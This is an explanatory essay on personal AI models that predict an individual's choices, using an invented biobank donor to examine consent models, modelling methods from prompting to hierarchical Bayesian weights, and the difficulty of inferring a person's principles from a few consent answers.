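# Personal AI models that extend a person's moral principles to questions they were never asked

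## Consent answers and the questions they leave open

A personal AI model is an AI system that answers questions as one particular person would. Its makers give it material about that person, such as survey replies, emails or past decisions, then ask it a question the person never answered. Researchers have built such models to stand in for survey respondents, predict patients' treatment choices and forecast individual moral judgments. The material could include a person's consent answers, which are her recorded decisions about what others may do with her body, tissue samples, data or likeness. Her refusal to let an insurer see her medical data may indicate something about her values, which a model could in principle apply to other questions. No published study appears to have trained a model on consent answers alone and then tested it on unrelated moral questions, so the evidence on whether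 this would work is indirect.

Biobanks, which store tissue and health data for research, accumulate consent answers. According to *General consent*, Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland has one question on its form about later research on the patient's data and samples, and another about joining the hospital's genomic biobank. The hospital can describe the later studies only in general terms because nobody has defined them yet. Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues (2019), in *Broad consent for biobanks is best*, note that a biobank may keep samples for decades and supply them to dozens or even hundreds of new projects a year. Most of that research is still unplanned when donors enrol.

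Ruth, an invented donor, leaves a blood sample and her medical records with a biobank. When she enrols, she agrees to a public hospital's cancer study and a university's study of Alzheimer's disease, but refuses a company's cosmetics study and a request to share her data with an insurer. Nobody asks her why. Six years later, the public hospital and a drug company want to use her sample together to develop a cancer treatment, and her earlier answers don't settle whether she would agree.

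### Ways of asking a donor

The biobank could write to Ruth and ask, just as clinical researchers have traditionally sought separate consent for each study. For a biobank this is slow and expensive, and the data set loses every donor who does not renew consent, as *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts* points out. People who get such requests too often may also start to answer them out of habit. Bioethicists have therefore designed several alternatives, which differ in how much the donor has to do and when.

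Broad consent requires the least from the donor. Ruth would make one decision at enrolment, after hearing about the biobank's aims and rules, and an ethics committee would then approve or reject each study. UK Biobank uses this model. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* describes it as consent to governance, meaning that the donor trusts the people who will apply the rules. Rothstein (2025) observes in *Reconsidering Open‐Ended Consent for Biospecimen and Health Record Research* that researchers often collect this open-ended agreement along with consent to a current project. Under broad consent, Ruth's four separate answers would not exist, and the committee would decide about the drug company without them.

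Tiered consent would let her choose among categories of research when she enrols, such as cancer research only, or public research but not private. This gives her more say when later studies fit the categories, but many do not. Mikkelsen and colleagues point out that much of the medical research in public institutions now has private partners, so a hospital's study with a drug company is both public and private. The biobank must then either turn down every borderline study or decide for itself, which the categories were meant to prevent.

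Meta-consent asks donors how they want to be asked. For each kind of data or research, a donor can choose to be asked every time, to be asked only about broad categories, to always allow use, or to never allow it. Ploug and Holm (2017), in *Eliciting meta consent for future secondary research use of health data*, tested this with a smartphone app in Denmark. They invited 1,000 adults and 221 finished, half of them in less than four and a half minutes. For private commercial research, 62% wanted to be asked every time, compared with about 30% for public research. Only 4% refused commercial research outright, and even fewer refused public research. The people who finished were somewhat better educated than Danes in general, and probably more comfortable with technology, so the percentages are rough. But the wide gap between commercial and public research suggests that donors care who runs a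 study as well as what it is for.

Dynamic consent adds a website or app where donors can change their minds. *Dynamic consent* (Kaye, Whitley and colleagues, 2014) describes a platform where a donor can agree to new studies one by one, set different preferences for different kinds of research, or withdraw from one project while staying in the rest. The donor's preferences travel with her sample in encrypted form, so laboratories elsewhere can see what she has allowed. *Reflections on dynamic consent in biomedical research* (Teare, Prictor and Kaye, 2020) reports that researchers had tried the approach in a number of projects over twelve years.

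The usual complaint about dynamic consent is that donors have to keep managing their choices, which can wear them out, as Alexiou, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025) write in *On the Complexities of Enabling Demonstrated Consent*. Kaye and colleagues had already replied that nobody has to do this, because donors can give broad consent on the platform, switch off the updates and come back years later if they wish. The reply is fair, but donors who do this have still only given broad consent, though through a better interface. When an unforeseen study arrives, they have said no more about it than anyone else under broad consent.

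Demonstrated consent, the newest of these proposals, is the only one that includes a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. In *Enabling Demonstrated Consent for Biobanking with Blockchain and Generative AI*, Barnes, Aboy and colleagues (2024) propose giving each sample a unique digital token on a blockchain, a shared ledger that is very hard to alter. The token would record the donor's preferences and what researchers have done with the sample. When a laboratory requests the sample, software would check the request against those preferences. The donor could also open a chat window and ask the language model what a study is about, in whatever style she finds easiest to follow. The model would give donors information but would not decide for them. Ruth would learn about the drug company's project from it and could then object.

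Alexiou and colleagues asked what happens to donors who never open the chat window. Such donors apparently remain under the broad consent terms, because the original proposal by Barnes and colleagues applies those terms wherever a donor has specified nothing further. Barnes and colleagues had no working prototype in 2024, and Barnes, the first author, runs a company that sells blockchain products to biobanks.

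All these models record what a donor permits, but none requires a record of why. Mikkelsen and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imagined donor who agrees to cancer research because she thinks it valuable and assumes it will not involve cloning human tissue. Years later, cloning becomes an important technique in some cancer research. The biobank sees that she agreed to cancer research and hands over her sample. This follows the terms of her consent but goes against her values, and the staff had no way of knowing that. Mikkelsen and colleagues would have a committee check every new study against the values set out in the original consent, and would regularly update donors so that they can withdraw. Another possibility is to have a computer work out what the donor would say.

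### From similar patients to one patient

That idea comes from a harder situation than Ruth's. A patient in a coma can't say whether she wants a ventilator, so doctors usually ask a relative or another surrogate for a substituted judgment, the decision the patient would make if she were able. Surrogates often get this wrong. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) asked whether the preferences of similar people might be a better guide.

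They imagined a 70-year-old Native American man with a doctorate and severe Alzheimer's disease who develops pneumonia. To predict whether he would want antibiotics, the doctor types his condition and characteristics into a computer, which looks up what people like him have said they would want. If 90% of highly educated Native American men over 50 would refuse antibiotics in that state, he probably would too. Data this detailed did not exist, so Shalowitz and colleagues tested a much cruder version. It predicted that any patient would want life-saving treatment if there was at least a 1% chance of recovering the ability to reason, remember and communicate. On hypothetical cases, it did about as well as the surrogates.

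In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler turned the idea into a formal proposal called the Patient Preference Predictor, now often shortened to P3. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, they wanted large surveys to collect people's demographic details, attitudes, values and relevant experiences, along with their choices in imagined medical situations. A statistical model would then estimate what a given patient would most likely choose. Critics objected that such a prediction draws on strangers' preferences and may have nothing to do with the patient's own reasons.

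Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, including Rid and Wendler, took up that objection in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (2024). Their Personalized Patient Preference Predictor, or P4, would be a language model trained on material from the patient. They describe a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. A P3 might indicate that most young women of her background would not want tube feeding to continue, while a P4 trained on her own writing and recorded behaviour might indicate that she would.

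The P4 could draw on a patient's emails, blog posts, social media and past treatment decisions. While still well, she could also answer questions about imagined treatments, or play through a series of forced trade-offs designed to bring out values she could not easily put into words. Relatives could fill in gaps. From this material, the P4 would predict which treatment she would choose, how she would want others to go about deciding for her, and how sure she would be.

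A P3 is most reliable on the medical situations in its surveys. Earp and colleagues think that a P4 is more likely to "infer the underlying structure of an individual's preferences" and so to cope with situations that no survey mentioned. This claim matters most for extending consent answers, but it was a forecast, because to their knowledge nobody had built a P4. They argued from related results in which language models predicted people's film ratings, or their answers to one survey from their answers to others, and one model convincingly imitated the philosopher Daniel Dennett's replies to new questions. They admitted that moving from film ratings to life-or-death decisions was "no small leap".

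Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues still had not completed a detailed prototype when they wrote *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), but they cited a preliminary one from another group, which used somewhat different machine-learning methods. A team at the National University of Singapore, where several of them work, is now developing the P4 as a "patient co-pilot". The project's page, NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, describes a system that gathers a person's priorities through a series of scenarios, applies them to new medical situations and shows which values lie behind each suggestion. In this use, unlike the original one, the person is awake and can disagree.

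Ruth is also awake, whereas the P4 is for patients who cannot answer. A biobank could write to her, so the argument for modelling her is that asking is costly and a nuisance, which is a weaker reason than asking being impossible. The closest parallel to her case is outside medicine. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) proposes an assistant that observes which data a user lets AI agents access, and then makes such decisions for her. The assistant infers new consent answers from earlier ones, all within one domain.

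### How a person gets into a model

Most of these systems start from a base model, a general language model trained on a very large body of text. It has learned patterns in how people in general write, argue and answer questions, but it has no information yet about a particular person, such as Ruth.

The simplest way to add her is prompting. Someone writes out her four answers, adds the new question about the drug company, and gives the whole text to the base model with an instruction to answer as she would. The model itself does not change, and without that text it has no information about her. *PrivacySIM* (2026), a test of how well language models simulate people's privacy choices, uses this method. The researchers give the model a profile of a real study participant and tell it to fill in a questionnaire about data sharing "exactly as this specific person would". In the permission assistant,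 the prompt contains the user's earlier decisions as examples. Its designers chose prompting partly because they had only a short history for each user. To compensate, they added a second method that, like P3, draws on the decisions of similar users.

Fine-tuning goes further: developers train the finished base model on a smaller, specialised set of texts, which alters the numbers inside the model that determine its output. Earp and colleagues had fine-tuning in mind for the P4, and suggest that developers could give some material more weight by repeating the training on it, so that answers to a medical questionnaire outweigh, say, a shopping history. Barnes and colleagues note that fine-tuning does not always improve on the base model. It also needs text to train on, and Ruth's four short answers provide very little.

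In what follows, the technique matters less than how much material a model has and how many parts of a life it comes from. A narrow model has a person's answers from one domain, such as Ruth's decisions about research. A broadly trained model either has material from many parts of her life or rests on a general language model and is used across many domains. Both handle unseen questions, whose answers are not in the material about her, by extrapolating from the answers she did give. The drug company's request is a near unseen question, because it involves a hospital, a company and a cancer study, and she has ruled on something like each of them. Whether it is wrong to break a promise to a dying parent is also an unseen question, but a narrow model of Ruth would have to extrapolate from her answers about cancer, Alzheimer's disease, cosmetics and insurance.

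## How a personal model answers a question it has not seen

Suppose the biobank builds a personal model of Ruth and enters the drug company's request. Her record doesn't contain an answer, so the system has to combine what she did say with something more general, such as what people with similar answers tend to think. Developers have five main ways to do this. They can put her whole record in the prompt, retrieve only the relevant parts, fine-tune a model on her writing, fit a small statistical model to her choices, or write out her principles for a language model to apply. Survey researchers, who call personal models "digital twins", have tried most of these. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), published twins differ mainly in their input data, which ranges from a handful of demographic facts to hundreds of answers per person, and in how the model receives that data.

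### The whole record in the prompt

Prompting is the simplest method. The system stores the person's record as text and sends all of it to the base model with each new batch of questions.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, simulated 1,052 American adults. Each participant talked to an AI interviewer for about two hours, producing about 6,500 words per person, and then filled in several surveys. In the current version of the study, the researchers give Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a prompt containing the interview, the survey answers or both, followed by up to four new questions with their answer options. They first remove the participant's real answers to those questions.

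A personal model can answer some questions by looking up what the person has already said. A participant who mentions having been on disability for 17 years has more or less answered a question about whether she has a supervisor at work. To see how common this is, Park and colleagues had Opus compare 200 transcripts with 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances. The transcripts stated the answer to 10.5% of the questions, and stated or implied it for 41.4%. For questions on social and moral attitudes, the figures were 1% and 24%. So the model answered about three in four moral questions even though two hours of talk had not clearly implied an answer.

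The model fills that gap with general knowledge. For one participant, the best clue to a view on the death penalty was a remark about being "very liberal or progressive, almost in all situations". To predict an answer from that remark, the model relies on what its base model has learned about liberals, so it will be wrong about a liberal who supports executions. Still, even on questions that the transcript neither answered nor clearly implied, it was 5 percentage points more accurate than the same model given only a short demographic description. It therefore used more than demographics, and seems to have combined faint clues from across the interview. The split between "implied" and "not implied" is somewhat uncertain, though, because Opus both made the predictions and assigned the labels.

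A long record also repeats a lot. When Park and colleagues deleted a random 80% of each interview, accuracy on the survey fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. This helps when a record has to be cut to fit a prompt's maximum length. An interview fits easily, but years of emails and posts probably would not, as Marchegiani (2026) points out in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. A person or program then has to choose what to include.

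### Retrieving the relevant parts

A retrieval system stores the record as a searchable collection of separate statements. It usually also stores an embedding of each statement, a list of numbers that another model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question comes in, the software computes its embedding, ranks the stored statements by how close their embeddings are to the question's, and copies the top few statements into the prompt. The rest of the process is the same as before.

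In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) built such a system one layer at a time, using a panel of Dutch households that answers surveys year after year. They gave the model 500 people's answers from before 2023 and had it predict answers the same people gave in 2023. In one version, the software picked earlier answers that shared words with the new questions. In another, it used embeddings, which can match questions on the same subject even if they share few words.

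With no personal information, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 matched 47.8% of the real answers on the panel's regular core questions. Adding 34 background facts, such as age and income bracket, brought it to 50.7%, and a written profile of the person's earlier answers brought it to 52.1%. Retrieval by shared words raised that to 52.9%, and retrieval by embeddings to 53.1%. The earlier answers helped, but the model reached about nine-tenths of its best score without knowing anything about the person. Many survey questions have one popular answer, and a model can do fairly well by giving it.

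For Ruth, retrieval would work well on the drug company's request. The software would find the relevant answers, in which she said yes to the hospital's cancer study and no to the cosmetics company. It would work badly on the question about a promise to a dying parent, because embeddings measure whether two texts are about similar subjects, and a principle can connect answers about quite different subjects. If Ruth objects to people using what she gave them for a purpose she never agreed to, that might bear on the promise, but a search for "promise" and "parent" probably wouldn't find her answer about an insurer.

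Even on nearer questions, the choice of search software matters a good deal. In *Beyond Recall*, Gulaya (2026) gave several commercial memory systems the same facts about a person and the same questions, then compared the ten facts each ranked highest. On average, any two systems shared 8.3% of their picks, and in over a third of comparisons they shared none, although the systems score similarly on standard tests of recall. Two personal models of Ruth could therefore contain the same record but answer from different parts of it. Marchegiani would have the software show the retrieved passages to the people deciding, without generating an answer.

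### Fine-tuning on the person's writing

A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it. Fine-tuning on Ruth's emails would make the words she wrote more probable. The prompt can then be short. The model receives the drug company's request and continues with tokens that are likely under its altered probabilities. It does not look up any particular email, and there is no easy way to trace the answer back to one.

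Marchegiani writes that such a model picks up a person's tone, vocabulary, recurring phrases and common views, but loses the context of each message. A chat message becomes a string of tokens, without the date, the recipient or any sign that the writer was joking. Something Ruth typed in a temper ten years ago counts as much as something she thought about for a week. No label will reliably mark a joke, but developers could restore the date and recipient by including them in the training text.

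Her more serious objection is that when a person has written nothing useful on a subject, the fine-tuned model still answers, with content supplied by the base model. Marchegiani imagines a base model whose training data happened to link Chinese takeaways and horror films with refusing life support after severe brain damage. After fine-tuning on a patient who likes both, it might predict that she would refuse too. The example is far-fetched, and Marchegiani offers no measurements. She also divides cases quite sharply into those where the record contains relevant evidence and those where the model relies on population patterns, while the interviews in Park and colleagues' study suggest that many cases fall in between, with weak personal clues. But fine-tuning does make a gap harder to notice, because a wrong paragraph in Ruth's own phrasing looks like something she said rather than a guess,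 as a wrong tick in a survey box would.

Other researchers fine-tune a model on many people's answers so that it learns to predict a person's response from their record. Each person's record still goes into the prompt, but the training changes how the model uses it. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (Deng, Ye and Candogan, 2026) describes a project that used 2.9 million responses from about 400,000 participants in social science experiments. Developers can also train on answers to moral dilemmas.

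Park and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model with downloadable weights. Given interviews and surveys in the prompt, it predicted 69.0% of answers before fine-tuning and 75.2% afterwards, compared with 72.8% for Opus without fine-tuning. When they fine-tuned it on demographic facts alone, it predicted only 62.2%, so the interviews and surveys improved its accuracy considerably. The comparison with Opus favors the smaller model because it had trained on other participants' answers to the test questions. The biobank could use this method for the drug company's request only after putting the same request to many other donors.

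### Fitting a small statistical model to the person's choices

A statistical model stores far less, just a short list of numbers for each person. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) builds one from answers to the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should stay on course or swerve, given who would die in each case. A session has 13 scenarios, which mix twenty kinds of character, such as children, doctors and pets. Some are passengers, and some are pedestrians crossing on a red light.

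The model first converts each outcome into counts of abstract features among those who survive. An old woman adds one to "old" and one to "female". Each respondent has a weight for every feature, showing how much it matters to her, and Kim and colleagues call these weights her moral principles. The value of an outcome is the sum of the counts multiplied by the weights:

u = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w_D f_D

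Here f₁ is the count of the first feature, w₁ is the person's weight on it, and D is the number of features. The probability that she chooses to swerve depends on the difference between the two outcomes:

P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^(−U)), where U = u(swerve) − u(stay)

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve. If the two outcomes have equal value, U is zero and the probability is one half. As the gap between the values grows, the probability approaches 0 or 1 but never reaches it, which allows for inconsistent choices. An invented respondent might place a weight of 0.5 on any human life and a further 0.8 on youth. If swerving saves one child and staying saves two adults, the values are 1.3 and 1.0, and the probability that she swerves is 57%. If swerving saves three children instead, the values are 3.9 and 1.0, and the probability is 95%. The model can predict her choice in a new scenario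 by counting the scenario's features and applying the same weights.

The hard part is finding the weights. A respondent makes 13 choices, and there are more features than that, so many different sets of weights would fit her choices equally well. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) notes that models based on one respondent's 13 choices have low accuracy, and that pooling respondents by country does better. Kim and colleagues combine the two. They assume that each person's weights come from a distribution for her group:

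wᵢ ~ Normal(w_g, Σ_g)

In this formula, wᵢ is the list of weights for person i, and w_g is the group's average list, which the researchers treat as the group's moral norm. The covariance matrix, Σ_g, records how much members differ on each feature and which weights tend to vary together. For example, people who put a high value on infants may also put a high value on pregnant women. If so, the model can use a respondent's choices about infants to estimate how much she values pregnant women before she has faced a scenario that includes them.

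The model then uses Bayes' rule to estimate everyone's weights and the group's distribution together. The plausibility of a set of weights for one person is proportional to the probability of her actual choices given those weights, multiplied by how common such weights are in her group. Statisticians call this a hierarchical Bayesian model because it has two levels, the individuals and the group they belong to.

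Kim and colleagues trained the hierarchical model on each respondent's first eight choices and tested it on the other five. They compared it with simpler models as they increased the number of respondents from 4 to 128. The hierarchical model kept improving, but a model that estimated each person's weights separately did not, because it learned nothing about one person from the others. American respondents also took longer to decide in scenarios where the hierarchical model put their choice close to fifty-fifty. This suggests that the weights capture something about how hard people find a choice, at least for dilemmas about cars.

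### The pull toward the group

A simplified formula shows what the group does to an individual's estimate:

estimate = n/(n+k) × own average + k/(n+k) × group average

The model estimates a person's answer by combining the average of her n past answers with the average for people like her, which counts as much as k answers. Suppose a donor rates her willingness to share samples with various hospitals on a scale from 0 to 1. Her own ratings average 0.9, the average for donors like her is 0.5, and k is 6. After four ratings, her own average gets four-tenths of the weight and the estimate is 0.66. After thirty, it gets five-sixths of the weight and the estimate is 0.83.

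| Ratings given | Weight on her own average | Weight on the group average | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| 30 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.83 |

Statisticians call this pull shrinkage. In the simplest case, k is the variance of one person's answers around her own average, divided by the variance between people's averages. k is large when individuals answer erratically or when members of the group are similar, and in both cases it makes sense to rely more on the group. Shrinkage reduces the total error over many people, but it makes estimates less accurate for unusual people who have said little. The donor in the example is much keener than average, and after four ratings the model puts her closer to the average donor than to her own stated view.

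A language model's general training plays a similar role by supplying a default answer, which the material about Ruth then has to shift. But the model has no explicit formula, so nobody sets k or can calculate how many answers Ruth would have to give to outweigh the general pattern. Researchers can only measure the default's influence by comparing the model's answers with the person's.

The statistical model can only process questions that its features describe, and its designers choose those features in advance. A language model doesn't have this limitation, which may be an advantage in this setting. A statistical model of Ruth with features for public hospitals, companies and insurers would produce no answer about a promise to a dying parent, while a language model given Ruth's same four answers would produce a fluent reply.

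The weights also reflect the answers a person gave on a particular day. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) had participants decide which of two patients should get a kidney, and repeated some of the comparisons in later sessions. Models fitted to different sessions gave significantly different predictions, possibly because participants had changed how they decided.

A weighted sum also fits some kinds of reasoning badly. A person may care about a patient's age only above 70, or insist on comparing urgency before anything else. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) combines a statistical model with a language model to handle such cases. The statistical model learns weights from the person's earlier choices between pairs of patients. The language model receives those weights, the resulting prediction for a new pair,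 the margin between the two patients and the person's own explanations of her choices. Its instructions are to treat the prediction as a "strong prior" and usually accept it when the margin is large. It may override the prediction when her explanations or a clear pattern in her choices favor the other patient.

### Writing out the person's principles

The last method relies even more on reasons. A language model reads the person's material once and writes a description of how she thinks, which the system stores. When a question arrives, a model receives the description with the question and uses it to work out an answer. Both models need general knowledge, the first to infer a principle from particular answers and the second to decide what that principle implies for a new case.

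*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025) tested short descriptions of this kind. One model turned examples of a person's ratings into a plain-language account of her values, and another predicted further ratings from the account alone. The account kept more than 70% of the useful information in the examples and predicted better than demographics did, though the examples were the most informative. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (2026) notes that other comparisons are mixed. When Park and colleagues replaced their interviews with bullet-point summaries, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. In Twin-2K-500, a data set of about 2,000 people who each answered 500 survey questions, a summary did worse than the full set of answers. The advantage of a written account is that Ruth could read it and object.

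Gulaya's paper takes the idea furthest. It describes a "behavioral specification", a document of about 5,000 words that software writes from a person's texts in five steps:

1. It imports and cleans the texts.
2. A language model extracts short statements about the person, using a fixed list of 46 verbs and phrases such as "avoids", "values" and "refuses to". The list steers it away from biography ("his father was violent") and toward patterns of behaviour.
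3. The software indexes the original passages, so that a reader can trace each claim to its source.
4. Another model turns the statements into three texts: numbered basic commitments, an essay on the person's values, and a set of predictions with notes on when each one applies.
5. A third model writes a summary that ties these together.

One prediction for Saint Augustine is that, when he has to account for a past failure, he will describe it in detail before defending himself. The prediction has a noted exception for when he is discussing someone else's failure. Processing an autobiography costs about a dollar.

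Gulaya tested the method on the autobiographies of 14 historical figures, including Augustine, Rousseau and Mary Seacole, a Jamaican-born nurse of the Crimean War. The software wrote each person's specification from one half of their book. A language model used the other half to write 39 questions about how the person would act or judge, without revealing the passage that held the answer. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, answered the questions with various kinds of help, and five language models scored its answers against the passage. A score of 1 meant a refusal or an irrelevant answer, 2 a wrong prediction, 3 the right area but the wrong outcome, 4 the right general direction, and 5 the specific outcome.

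Nine of the 14 were people about whom Haiku could say little without help. Their average scores were as follows.

| Material in the prompt | Approximate length in tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1.55 |
| Specification | 7,000 | 2.23 |
| All extracted facts | 10,000 | 2.35 |
| Facts and specification | 17,000 | 2.44 |
| Original text | 163,000 | 2.46 |
| Original text and specification (eight people) | 170,000 | 2.59 |

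The specification alone produced about three-quarters as much improvement as the original text, at a small fraction of the length. This compression is more impressive than the predictions, since every average in the table is below 3, which puts the typical answer between a wrong prediction and one in the right area with the wrong outcome. When Haiku was given both the facts and the specification, 55% of its answers improved by at least one grade. The largest group, a third of all answers, went from a refusal or an irrelevant answer to a wrong or generic one. Only about 7% rose to a 4 or 5.

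With the same change, the share of answers in which Haiku hedged or declined fell from 41.2% to 0.4%. Gulaya counts this as a success, but it is also a hazard in a model that speaks on someone's behalf, because most of the new answers were wrong.

The specification is supposed to add the principles that connect the facts, and on some questions it seems to have done so. One question was how Seacole would respond when a delirious patient took her for a member of his family. Given only the facts, Haiku replied that they didn't cover the situation. With the specification added, it predicted that she would not correct him and would put his comfort above accuracy. All five judges gave this prediction a 5. In the book, a dying man makes this mistake and she cannot bring herself to correct him. The prediction extrapolates from a general pattern of compassion to a specific moral view about deceiving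 the dying.

Such cases were rare. Across all 14 people, adding the specification to the facts raised the average score by only 0.08 points, and about 2% of answers improved by two grades or more. On questions that needed a plain fact, the specification sometimes made the answer worse.

Gulaya also gave Haiku the wrong person's specification. Compared with no help, the correct specification raised scores by 0.35 points, while deliberately mismatched ones lowered them by 0.25. Randomly paired specifications still raised scores by 0.15. So the content matters, but part of the benefit seems to come from descriptions that would fit many people.

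The design leaves other doubts. Language models wrote the questions, answered them and marked the answers, and no human checked a sample. Both halves of each book come from one author telling one story, often decades afterwards, so a pattern found in both may reflect how the author told the story more than how they lived. The subjects are long dead and their books are public, so Haiku's training data may have included them. Running the software again on the same book produced noticeably different text, and for Augustine, about whom Haiku already had a fair amount of information, the effect changed sign in two of three reruns. Gulaya also develops the software. Until someone repeats the test with living people, who could say whether the principles are theirs, the results indicate the direction of the effect but don't reliably measure its size.

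A written principle also needs limits, as the note about Augustine shows. Deng and colleagues had software learn such limits from data in order to predict whether people would buy a product at a given price. From 20 people's choices about 20 products, the software identified two traits, restraint in spending and a liking for distinctive brands, along with a rule for when each should affect the prediction. It then described those traits in each person using seven of their survey answers. For 30 new people and 20 new products, a small OpenAI model correctly predicted 62.3% of choices from this material, compared with 57.3% from the full survey record. The gap was slightly larger when the researchers scored the same predictions against the answers people gave in a later round.

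That model therefore did better with a few relevant answers and a rule for using them than with a long record. But the software found the rule by trial and error on 400 known choices of exactly the same kind. Ruth has made four decisions, and any rule for applying them to questions about promises or dying parents would have to come from another source.

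## Inferring a principle from a few answers

The missing rule would have to be a principle, a general consideration that Ruth accepts and that explains several of her answers. A model can answer without one by finding the past cases that most resemble the new one and answering the same way. But the joint cancer project resembles both the hospital study Ruth accepted, which also involved a hospital and cancer, and the cosmetics study she refused, which also involved a company. To choose between them, a model needs to know which resemblances matter to Ruth, and that depends on her reasons.

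Patterns can mislead even a careful observer. Philip Converse's *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964) describes a visitor to the Shakers, a religious sect in America, who already knows the Amish. Both groups dress plainly and keep apart from the secular world, so the visitor expects the Shakers to share the Amish dislike of new technology. But the Shakers prized labour-saving devices and built a prototype of the washing machine. The visitor's guess was sensible, but the Shakers' reasons for keeping apart evidently didn't include a distrust of machines.

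### Two principles that fit Ruth's answers

Either "no commercial users" or "only research that treats illness" would explain Ruth's four answers so far. Treated as complete rules, the two principles would lead to different decisions on two requests she has never received.

| Request | "No commercial users" | "Only research that treats illness" | Ruth's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public hospital's cancer study | Yes | Yes | Yes |
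| University's Alzheimer's study | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Company's cosmetics study | No | No | No |
| Sharing data with an insurer | No | No | No |
| Drug company's cancer trial | No | Yes | Not asked |
| University study of the genetics of voting | Yes | No | Not asked |

In Ruth's record, no commercial request had anything to do with treating illness, and every non-commercial one was about a disease. She could approve twenty more university studies of disease and refuse twenty more cosmetics companies, and the model would still have no evidence about which principle she holds. A single question about a drug company's own cancer trial would help distinguish them. If she agrees, "no commercial users" is wrong, and if she refuses, treating illness is not enough for her. The joint project is a poorer test, since she might agree to it only because a public hospital is involved.

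Even the better question leaves some doubt. Two yes-or-no features make four kinds of request, and Ruth has answered two of them. She could say yes or no to each of the other two, so four rules fit her answers. Besides the two in the table, she might require a study to be both non-commercial and about illness, or she might accept any study that meets either condition. Her answer about the drug company would rule out two of these rules, and her answer about the voting study would then identify the right one.

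The number of possible rules grows quickly as features are added. Suppose it also matters whether the user could turn the data against her, as an insurer might. Three features make eight kinds of request, of which Ruth has answered three. She could say yes or no to each of the other five, so 2⁵ = 32 rules fit her answers. Most of them are too odd for anyone to hold, but her four answers don't determine which of the plausible ones is hers. A model has to choose using other information, such as the answers of other donors or the text its base model learned from.

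Ruth's answers also fit both narrower and wider principles: "no company may use my blood", "no company may use anything of mine" and "nobody should profit from what others give freely". Only the last is about how people in general should behave, so only it could help with moral questions beyond her own consent. A model that uses it can answer far more questions, but has no more evidence for it than for the narrowest principle.

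Real people asked about donating cells raise both of the concerns in the table. *Japanese attitudes toward cell donation in human brain organoid research* (2025) reports a survey on donating cells under broad consent, when researchers might use them to grow small pieces of brain-like tissue. Of the participants, 15% were willing, 36% were unwilling and 37% said it depended. Among the 64 people who explained what it depended on, ten wanted researchers to use their cells only for particular purposes, mainly medical research. Thirteen gave a different condition, that they could trust the researcher or institution.

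*Biobanking knowledge and donation willingness among musculoskeletal patients in England* (2026) found that patients who objected to or hesitated about giving surgical waste, urine or saliva worried mainly about commercial use. With clinical information, they worried more about police, social services or local councils getting hold of it. Ruth's two refusals may also have separate reasons. Perhaps she thinks cosmetics are too trivial a use for her blood, and fears that the insurer would raise her premiums. If so, no single principle led her to refuse both, although a model could easily find one that fits.

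### Four distances from a recorded answer

How much these ambiguities matter depends on how far the new question is from the record. Four distances are worth distinguishing.

| Distance | Question for Ruth | What the model has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded question | May the public hospital examine your stored blood to learn about tumours? | That she has already answered this |
| New case in the same domain | May the hospital and a drug company use your sample together to develop a cancer treatment? | Which features of a request matter to her |
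| New domain, same principle | May a software company use recordings of your voice to train a speech program? | How general her principle is |
| Domain where another principle may take over | Is it wrong to break a promise to a dying parent? | Whether her principle applies, and what could outweigh it |

The main doubt about the reworded question is whether Ruth would give the same answer twice. The joint project raises the problem of rival principles. For the voice recordings, the principle "no commercial users" clearly implies a refusal, if it covers more than her body and medical data. "Only research that treats illness" is harder to apply, because it seems to rule out an ordinary speech program but might favour one that helps stroke patients to talk.

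Ruth's view on the promise is even harder to infer, because even if she refused the insurer on a principle that also applies to promises, other principles may outweigh it. Suppose she promised her mother never to sell the family house, and now needs the money to care for a sick child. Loyalty, honesty and the child's needs are all relevant, and her biobank record contains no evidence of how she would rank them.

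### From general consent to particular uses

Even within one domain, people's answers to general questions poorly predict their answers to specific ones. *The moral concerns of biobank donors* (De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey of 1,599 American adults from a nationally representative panel. Respondents read about an imaginary biobank that asks for blanket consent, the survey's name for broad consent. Of those who answered, 68% were willing to donate on these terms. The researchers then described seven possible uses of the samples, in random order, and asked whether respondents would still give blanket consent "even if" their samples might be used in each way.

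| Possible use | Willing to give blanket consent |
|---|---|
| No particular use mentioned | 68% |
| Making stem cells with the donor's genetic code | 70.1% |
| Growing human kidneys or other organs in pigs | 64.2% |
| Studying the evolution of ethnic groups | 64.0% |
| Finding genes that make some people more violent | 58.1% |
| Making vaccines against biological weapons | 56.5% |
| Developing patents and profits for companies | 55.2% |
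| Developing safer and more effective abortion methods | 49.5% |

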